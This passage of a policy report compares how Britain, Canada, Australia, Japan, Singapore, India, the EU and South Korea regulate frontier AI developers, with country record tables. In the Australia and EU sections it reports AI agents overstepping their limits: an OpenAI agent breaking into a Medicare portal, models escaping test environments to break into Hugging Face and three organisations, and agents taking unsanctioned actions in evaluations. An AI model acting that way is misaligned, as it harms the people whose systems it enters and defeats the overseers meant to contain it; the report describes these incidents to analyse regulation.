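The institute is ministers' best evidence for their policy. Britain worked to find out what models can do before deciding what the law should require, and three years later the institute's staff can brief a prime minister on a danger with some authority. Burnham credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding "a global asset". A statute drafted in 2023 might also have aged badly, because Parliament would have had to describe the most powerful models of that year, and companies now train far more powerful ones.

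The British approach has also had some success with companies, which submitted models for testing without being compelled. This spared both sides an argument over what the law could require. Under a legal duty, companies might have done only the minimum their lawyers advised, and a company that resented the duty could have released its model later in Britain than elsewhere. Labour ministers add that most AI systems are best regulated at the point of use, where people suffer the harm and regulators already have powers.

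These points justify founding the institute, but the case for testing first depends on the government understanding the risks in time to legislate, and the institute's directors now doubt that it will. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI development "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for conclusive evidence could legislate too late, especially since passing a bill takes months even when ministers agree on its contents.

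The argument for relying on cooperation has also weakened. Voluntary access worked while companies wanted to give it, but when a company withholds its newest model, the institute loses access to the one it most needs to see. Ministers could answer that one refusal does not prove a pattern, and that a legal power would be hard to enforce against a company based in California. The second point has some merit, but Britain already enforces data protection and competition law against foreign technology companies that do business in the UK.

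Regulation at the point of use can address harms such as unfair loan decisions. It does much less about cyberattacks carried out with a model's help, because the criminals will not be registered with any regulator. The developer is the obvious party to regulate for that risk, as Labour recognised in its manifesto.

The critics' disagreement over which law to pass also weakens their case. The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a comprehensive regime with a new regulator, the LabourList contributor wants a ban on superintelligence, and Labour's pledge covered only a few companies. Consulting on all of these proposals would probably take years. But all of them would place some legal duty on the most capable developers, and a narrow bill could do that without settling the other disagreements.

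### The British country record

| Line | Entry for the United Kingdom, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Promise | June 2024: binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, no deadline, adopted by Burnham. November 2026: a G20 compact on AI safety, due November 2027, legal form unstated. September 2024: signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, not ratified |
| Legal force of the home rules | No binding law on frontier developers' safety. Schwab's team counted twelve binding provisions that deal with general-purpose AI in other ways, and general laws such as data protection also apply. The white paper's principles and the institute's testing approach are soft law. The October clause on inspecting AI companies is before Parliament |
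| Whom the rules bind | Mainly organisations that deploy or use AI. No duty on developers to assess risks or test models |
| Whether anyone applies them | Existing regulators enforce general law, as the ICO did with Snap. For frontier developers, no binding duty to apply. The institute tests models when companies agree |
| Reason for any shortfall | Government: understand the risks first (2023), regulate at the point of use (2025), agree international principles first (2026). Others: competing priorities and lack of urgency |

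The government has twice changed its reason for not passing an AI law. Each reason is defensible, and ministers may have believed all of them. But the newest one may not explain the lack of a law, since Britain also had none before anyone gave that reason. Establishing the likelier causes, at home and abroad, requires evidence beyond ministers' statements.

### Verdicts on the three kinds of leadership

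Britain led international talks on AI safety in 2023 and shared that role in 2024. It persuaded the United States and China to agree to one text on frontier AI, and its summit launched a scientific report that is still published. It then declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 and had less influence over later summits, whose hosts changed the focus. Burnham's G20 plan could restore Britain's position, but it has not yet been carried out. Its success will depend on whether the Manchester text covers frontier models at all and whether the United States and China both accept it.

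Britain's claim to lead on AI safety has the most support in testing. It founded the first AI safety institute, gives it about eight times the funding of its American counterpart and has shared its testing tools internationally. Britain's lead is in skill, however, because its institute has less authority than the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can act on the results of an evaluation, while the British institute may have to ask for access to a model before it can test it.

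Britain does not lead in writing AI safety rules, and it has no duties in force for frontier developers. Labour has not yet kept its pledge, but it has until the next general election, due by August 2029, to do so. If Parliament passes the October clause, officials will no longer need a company's consent to examine its models, which would change the assessment of the rules' legal force. The assessment of whom the rules bind would change much less, because developers would still have no standing duty to make those models safe.

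## Countries that lead abroad without binding rules for AI developers

Britain's shortfall is easy to describe because Labour promised in writing to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. Canada, Australia, Japan, Singapore and India have also had prominent roles in international work on AI. In December 2026, none of the five had a binding rule in force requiring developers of frontier models to assess their models' risks or test them, but only some of their governments had ever said they would impose one.

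There is a gap in the strict sense only when a government breaks a promise by announcing a binding rule and then dropping it. A government that says it will rely on voluntary rules and then delivers them is being consistent, though the rules may still be too weak. Arguing that they are too weak requires showing what the risks are and why guidance cannot contain them, while a broken promise can be established from the announcement and evidence that the government gave up the rule.

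International commitments rarely determine whether a country adopts binding rules for AI developers. All five governments signed the ministers' statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, but its wording on frameworks is loose enough that non-binding guidance would satisfy it.

It can be hard to tell whether a government has announced a rule. A manifesto pledge or a government bill counts as an announcement. A consultation paper is weaker evidence, because a government that asks for views may still change its mind. Elections add to the difficulty, because a new government does not take on every plan of the last one, even when the same party stays in power.

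### Canada

Canada has helped found several international bodies that work on AI. With France, it launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, a forum in which governments and independent experts study AI policy. It was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. At home, it is the only one of the five countries whose government has introduced a bill that would impose duties on AI developers.

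Justin Trudeau's government introduced Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy package. It would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm or face fines. Critics disliked that the definition of "high-impact" was left to later regulations. In late 2023, ministers proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee when it lapsed in January 2025, after Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Mark Carney replaced him as prime minister in March and won an election in April. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, did not bring the act back, and said in June that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

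Canada held the G7 presidency that year, and the Kananaskis summit showed the same change of emphasis. In their AI statement, the G7 leaders launched a "grand challenge" to bring AI into public services and a roadmap to help small firms adopt it. They did not promise to test or regulate frontier models.

Within two weeks in June 2026, the Canadian government published a national AI strategy and introduced a privacy bill and an online safety bill to replace AIDA, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026). The Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University describes the strategy as an attempt to fill the gaps left by AIDA and an older research strategy. On safety, the industry department, ISED, plans to spend C$50 million on expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute, create a certification programme for trustworthy products and "proactively work with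 frontier AI companies", but developers could ignore these measures without breaking any law.

The online safety bill, Bill C-34, comes closer to imposing a duty on developers. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, it would create a Digital Safety Commission with powers to audit companies, issue compliance orders and penalise services that fail to comply. The bill would apply to chatbots as well as social media, and it defines a chatbot service by five tests. In *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the law firm Osler says it thinks ChatGPT and Claude meet four of them. The remaining test, which is uncertain, is whether a person could use the system to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. General assistants may well meet it, because it depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its maker intended.

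OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore owe duties under Canadian law, but only as operators of a chat service. Osler describes obligations on harmful content, chatbot behaviour and transparency, which would do little about a model that can help someone plan a cyberattack. The bill would probably not cover an assistant that a company offers only to its own staff.

Canada's proposed *Safe Social Media Act* had reached second reading in the House of Commons by August, according to the Parliament of Canada's page on the bill. The government failed to pass online harms bills in 2021 and 2024. In September Carney told his MPs that he would press on and that he wanted Canada "to lead the world" in making safe digital tools, as quoted in the Western Standard's *Carney vows to press ahead with Bill C-34 online safety law*. That is mostly an ambition for Canadian industry, which could fulfil it with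 new products and no new rules.

Carney's government has also claimed a role in international rules. In November 2026 it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding declaration led by France. Ten companies that also signed agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories also agreed that governments need to develop legal frameworks for AI. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

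On 3 December Solomon went further and said the world urgently needed an AI safety board. He and Carney want to model it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. He would not say whether other governments had agreed to it, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). At the same event he announced C$2 million for the Canadian institute's cybersecurity research. A few weeks earlier Carney had announced C$1.6 billion for Cohere, the country's best-known AI developer.

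### Australia

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing before release, human oversight and record-keeping. The paper treated the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk regardless of their use, so the guardrails would have covered some developers directly. It is debatable whether this was a promise, because the paper was a consultation. But it offered a choice between three ways of making the guardrails compulsory, according to the manufacturing body AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, so readers could reasonably conclude that the government had decided to have them.

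Husic left the cabinet after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until officials had checked which risks existing laws already covered. The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources), made existing laws "the foundation" and gave a new AI Safety Institute the job of testing models and advising regulators. It did not mention the guardrails. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) described them as "dumped" in its first sentence.

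In the same chapter, the department described Australia as a "trusted leader in our region" on AI governance and promised a strategy for regional leadership. The government was claiming to lead just as it set aside its only proposal for binding duties on developers. However, it said it would not hesitate to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a "world-leading" framework of Australian AI standards in a release titled *AI in Australia's interests*. Most of the detail was about data centres' use of power and water and about protecting artists' work. An interviewer asked Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, whether his predecessor, Husic, had been right after all. Ayres replied by talking about data centres.

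The Australian government turned to frontier models only after a security breach. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported the break-in on 10 September, 83 days later and at least 29 days after its security team had recorded it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

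On 10 November Albanese announced that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would face legal duties, which a new regulator would enforce with significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
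- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the government updates its standards

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One was to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. Another suggestion was to create an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

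There is no draft bill yet. The government has not said how it will define a frontier company, what counts as "rapidly" or when the duties will begin, and Information Age expects legislation in 2027. In the Medicare case, the notification duty would have shortened OpenAI's delay, but it would not have removed the further nine days that passed inside the Australian government before the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute were told. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tips from the public, so a useful law would also have to specify whom companies must tell.

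A parliamentary committee has since worked out some of the missing detail. In its final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. Companies that train models overseas could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. The committee would also bar regulators from using mandatory disclosures about some incidents to penalise the companies that made them, but regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to hide mistakes, though the protection might also shield a careless developer.

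### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

Japan started the G7's work on rules for advanced AI when it chaired the group in 2023. That year, the Hiroshima AI Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, both voluntary. The code's eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, securing models against theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated content.

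The OECD opened a questionnaire in February 2025 to help the G7 find out whether companies were following the code. Each company describes how it identifies, evaluates and manages risks, protects its information, governs itself and handles incidents. It also describes what it publishes about its systems, how it helps people recognise AI-generated content, what safety research it funds and how its work serves wider public interests. On risk evaluation, for example, it explains whether it uses red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, and whether it brings in outsiders. The OECD publishes the answers on its website so that anyone can compare them.

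The first reports under the OECD's reporting framework appeared in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with Japanese companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank. The framework goes further than the White House pledges of 2023, which had no monitoring mechanism, because every participant answers the same questions. But the OECD does not audit the answers or set a minimum standard, so a company that does little testing can say so and still complete its report. At Kananaskis, the G7 leaders promised only to "raise awareness" of the framework.

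Japan has followed the same approach at home. In May 2025 its parliament passed an AI law under which businesses should try to cooperate with government policy. Officials may look into cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance and advice, but the law contains no fines. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to do more to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, but the AI law gave ministers no penalty to impose if X refused.

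In early 2024 a working group of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law under which the state would designate developers of the most powerful models, require reports from them and punish violations. The government never adopted the draft as its own policy, so dropping it broke no government promise. Japan's choices were consistent, since it said it preferred cooperation, wrote a voluntary code, helped to create a reporting system for that code and passed a domestic law on the same lines.

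Japan's position on the Paris call, the newest international text, is less clear. Global News named Japan among the first governments to endorse it, but BetaKit's list of signatories does not include Japan.

### Singapore

Singapore's best-known contribution is bringing together researchers who seldom collaborate on safety. In April 2025 it invited more than 100 specialists, including some from American and Chinese institutions, to agree on which safety problems most needed research. The participants looked for topics on which rival companies and countries would gain from sharing results, such as better methods for measuring dangerous capabilities. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May, imposes no obligations and divides the research into assessing a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release.

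Singapore also launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022 and made it open source a year later. A company runs the tests on its own system, for instance to check whether a loan model treats groups of applicants differently, and receives a report. The toolkit was designed for conventional AI, so in 2024 Singapore added Project Moonshot, which helps developers test applications built on large language models. The government has also published model governance frameworks for generative AI and, in January 2026, for AI agents.

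These are useful tools, but AI Verify does not set a standard that systems must meet. A company whose system does badly can fix it, release it anyway or keep the report to itself. Singapore has binding rules on some uses of AI, including a 2024 law against deepfakes of election candidates, but these rules apply to the people who publish the material.

In 2023 an official responsible for AI at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which developed AI Verify, said Singapore was not then looking at regulating AI. Singapore promised guidance, tools and international cooperation, and it has delivered all three. Of the five countries, it is the clearest example of a consistent choice.

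### India

India hosted the 2026 summit without an AI statute. In November 2025 it had published AI governance guidelines under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme (Hill, 2025). The guidelines rest on seven principles, one of which puts innovation ahead of restraint. The committee that drafted them concluded that existing laws could handle most of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. It proposed amending those laws where necessary, collecting reports of AI incidents in a national database and giving the country's new AI Safety Institute a role in testing.

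The summit declaration's preference for voluntary measures therefore matched India's domestic policy and was unsurprising given the guidelines.

India's earlier record is less consistent. In March 2023 a minister presented plans for a broad Digital India Act that would have regulated high-risk AI. A month later the IT ministry told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law, and the Digital India Act never became law. On 1 March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and within two weeks the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

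The advisory would have been among the strictest rules anywhere if enforceable, but lawyers doubted it had legal force. Since then ministers have preferred targeted rules. In February 2026 they introduced binding requirements for online platforms to label synthetic media and remove unlawful content quickly. These requirements could affect a company that runs an image generator, but they do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

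### Which shortfalls are gaps

The country records below give the position on 5 December 2026.

| Country | Promise | Legal force of the home rules | Whom the rules bind | Whether anyone applies them | Reason for any shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AIDA, June 2022, lapsed January 2025; online safety and privacy laws, June 2026 | Soft law on AI, plus general laws; Bill C-34 not known to have passed | Mainly organisations that use AI; the bill would add chatbot operators | No developer duty to apply | Government: too much emphasis on regulation |
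| Australia | Ten guardrails, proposed September 2024, set aside December 2025; duties on frontier companies, announced November 2026 | General laws and voluntary guidance | Mainly organisations that use AI | No developer duty to apply; the institute advises regulators | Government: existing laws as the foundation |
| Japan | A voluntary international code; cooperation at home | A statute without penalties; soft law | Businesses, through a duty to try to cooperate | Officials advise and make requests | No shortfall against the promise |
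| Singapore | Guidance, testing tools and international cooperation | Soft law on AI; binding rules on some uses | Publishers of banned material, not developers | Companies test themselves | No shortfall against the promise |
| India | Guidelines and existing laws, November 2025 | Soft law; binding rules on synthetic media | Online platforms | No developer duty to apply | Government: no separate law needed for now |

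Australia has the clearest gap in the strict sense. Its government proposed binding duties, put them aside and offered guidance instead. The proposals paper was about how to make the guardrails compulsory, and the government then stopped. A defender could say, with some force, that a proposals paper commits nobody, and that the government kept the option of acting later and has now used it. The November announcement is a new promise and needs its own entry. It covers frontier companies, while the 2024 guardrails would also have covered, for example, a firm selling software that screens job applicants. Australia could therefore keep its new promise in full without restoring everything in the old one.

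Canada is harder to classify. Trudeau's government promised binding duties but failed to pass them in two and a half years, and the bill, AIDA, died when Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. That gap between promise and law lasted as long as his government did. Carney's government never promised to revive AIDA, so it broke no promise of its own by not doing so, although both governments are Liberal. It did promise online safety legislation, which it has introduced but not yet passed. BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* reports that Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" in September. He will break that promise only if the bill fails or loses its powers. Canada is also urging other governments to create an AI safety board while placing no binding requirements on its own frontier developers. This is an awkward difference between its ambitions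 abroad and at home, but it does not yet break a promise.

India's policy was mostly consistent, except for one advisory rule that it announced and withdrew within two weeks. Counting the advisory as a gap would be technically correct but unhelpful, because the ministry had never built its policy around it and few people outside the industry relied on it. The record should mention it in a note.

This way of sorting countries favours governments that promise little. Singapore gets a better verdict than Australia, even though Australia, unlike Singapore, is preparing to impose duties on developers. The verdicts measure whether governments do what they say. The columns on legal force and on whom the rules bind are more useful for judging how well a country is protected.

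*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer have little power over how companies build models and should concentrate on how people deploy them. On that view, Japan and Singapore are being realistic in not binding developers. The paper also includes the argument that a national law may improve what officials know without making a model any safer, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra safety documents only for the countries that demand them.

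Australia's approach is to make the duties a condition of operating in its market. That could work for incident reports, which a company can send to the government without changing its product. The Medicare case shows why a government would want those reports. Independent evaluation will be harder to secure this way, because a company would have to open its models to outsiders and might decide that the Australian market does not justify doing so.

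## The European Union and South Korea: laws passed, then delayed or softened

Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab's team mapped, only the European Union and South Korea have a binding law that places duties on AI providers across the economy. Both have also claimed a role in international AI governance. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), said in September 2023 that Europe and its partners should lead the way on a new global framework for AI. South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit in May 2024 and passed its AI Framework Act that December.

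A government can pass a law and still fall short of it by applying it late, cutting duties from it or leaving its powers unused. An assessor can check for this by comparing the date when a duty was due with the date when it applies, the duties enacted with those still in force, and the powers granted with those used. The original dates have to come from the law as first adopted, because the consolidated version of an amended law shows only the new dates.

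### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. An early stage, on 2 August 2025, covered general-purpose models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidance on these rules, which require every provider to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

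Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold that Schwab's team used to define the frontier. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a provider above it can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group. Developers of these models must:

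- notify the Commission that they are building one
- evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Newer models got no grace period. Developers replace their leading models so quickly that the exception probably covers few of today's frontier models.

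### The Code of Practice

The Act gives developers little detail on how to meet these duties, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a company writes a safety framework, reports to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) on each model it releases, and usually brings in outside evaluators. The company has to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

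The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Act requires only that companies report without undue delay. In Australia, OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare break-in, which suggests why a fixed deadline is useful.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. The code binds only its signatories because it is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act and creates no new law. Meta still has to meet every requirement in the Act, but must show its compliance some other way. Signing the code does not give a company a legal presumption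 of compliance.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's main rules for "high-risk" AI were due to apply.

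High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services, or as safety components in regulated products.

| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
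| Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
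| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change the articles that classify models with systemic risk and set their developers' duties. The rules for frontier developers took effect on the dates the EU had set in 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises Anton Leicht's criticism that the Act's implementation has been repeatedly delayed, which applies to the high-risk rules but not to these.

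The postponement also lets some high-risk systems avoid the rules after the new deadline. A system already on the market by then stays outside the rules unless its maker significantly changes its design, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in 2027 can therefore avoid duties it would have had to meet under the original timetable, possibly for as long as anyone sells it. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which have to comply by August 2030.

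The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty on companies altogether, but Parliament refused, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Some companies will also have to register less information about systems they have judged not to be high-risk.

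Under the 2024 Act, the Commission could approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, giving it general validity across the EU. Legislators have since removed this power, reasoning that codes with limited legal effect did not need such approval. The removal affects frontier developers indirectly, though it is debatable how far an approved code would have bound a company such as Meta.

The Omnibus strengthened enforcement in other respects. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, along with powers to enter premises, examine records and impose daily penalties. Because of these powers and the new ban, the law was only partly a retreat.

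The changes also affect how to read global rankings. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar credits the AI Act with roughly two-thirds of all the enforceable protections gained worldwide since the first edition. But the index's data end in September 2025, and the Act's high-risk duties will not apply before December 2027.

### Whether the delay was necessary

Legislators gave their reasons for the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation. The technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. Legislators argued that keeping the original date would raise costs too much to be worthwhile.

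This argument has some merit. Without a standard, a small company that makes hiring software can't easily tell what data or accuracy is adequate. It might pay for one solution and then have to replace it when the standard appears, while a large competitor could afford to prepare for several outcomes.

But public bodies caused part of the problem. Governments had not set up their national authorities on time. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are missing, but according to the recitals these were late too, as was official guidance. A government that can use its own missed deadline to justify postponing everyone else's has little reason to be quicker next time.

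The Commission had proposed that the duties start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this and chose fixed dates. They were probably right, because under the Commission's plan a slow standards committee could have held up the law. But the standards may still not be ready by December 2027, in which case legislators may face the same choice again.

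The shortage of standards would have been a weak reason to postpone the rules for frontier models, because the code of practice for those models was ready three weeks before the duties began.

### France

France, which hosted the 2025 summit, argued for lighter rules on general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Mistral, a French developer founded that year, also lobbied against strict duties. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the deal negotiators reached in December reserved the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk. A few days later, President Macron complained that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced. France still voted for the Act in February 2024.

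On 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, France and Germany backed a one-year delay to the high-risk rules.

France has taken fairly consistent positions at home and abroad, and it has no binding national rules on general-purpose AI to compare them with. Because it belongs to the EU, it is subject to the AI Act, a stronger law than it asked for. The Act may bind Mistral more than other countries' rules would, because a model trained with too little computation to meet a threshold of 10^26 operations can still meet the EU's lower one. When France led the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, it was already applying a law it had tried to soften.

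### How the Commission has used its powers

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had duties under the Act, but the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. During that year, the AI Office discussed risk assessments with developers in "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

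Those powers escalate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set of requests, it asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and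 had not joined the informal dialogues.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that Anthropic's testing partner had misconfigured the environment, which gave Claude real internet access. The Commission sent both companies questions in October and received their answers on 24 November. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say it plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was officially still assessing the replies on 6 December.

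The legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it does not apply to a model that its developer is still testing. According to a Commission official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader theory, that the escapes could show the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. The official's version would let the Commission act only after an escape, while the broader one would let it examine how a company prepares its tests. Such escapes are not rare. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten of its own evaluation runs, according to Schwab's team.

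Staffing will limit what the office can do. In July it had 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked many questions but announced no fine or formal finding against a model developer. This is a slow start, but a regulator needs to establish the facts before it can defend a penalty in court, so it is not yet evidence of reluctance. American hostility to EU technology rules may also make officials careful.

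### South Korea's Framework Act

The Framework Act, often translated as the AI Basic Act, leaves many details to an Enforcement Decree, a set of rules issued by the government. The Ministry of Science and ICT took public comments on a draft between 12 November and 22 December 2025. Two days after comments closed, the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and said it would keep the text largely unchanged, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

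The Act covers companies that develop AI or offer products based on it. Providers of generative and "high-impact" AI must tell users in advance that they are using AI, and larger foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea. The strictest safety duties apply to the largest models. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that generally sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds criteria based on risk. Developers of models above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents and submit the results. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so fewer companies will have to comply.

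These duties come from Article 32 of the Act. Under Article 30, companies should make an effort to have high-impact AI verified or certified before they offer it. Schwab's team counted this as a binding evaluation duty in its detailed findings, but because the article only calls for an effort, the team could still report in its summary that it found no such duty on developers outside the EU. South Korea requires the largest developers to assess risks, but does not firmly require anyone to have a model tested.

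The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Companies can be fined for failing to notify users, appoint a representative or obey a corrective order. If a developer failed to assess a frontier model's risks, the ministry could fine it only if it ignored an order to correct the failure.

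The ministry has promised not to use even these powers for at least a year. Yoo (2026) reported the day before the Act took effect that this grace period covers both fact-finding investigations and fines. It runs until 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and there is no public sign of any penalty under the Act so far.

Some critics consider the law too weak, while others consider it too burdensome. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from an association of privacy professionals, accuses the government of delaying the law's consequences and narrowing its reach. It cites official documents in which the ministry said it wanted an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the law's National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, and reads this as a shift from oversight to growth. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's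 AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank that favours lighter regulation, calls the definitions too broad, the computing thresholds blunt and the reporting burdensome.

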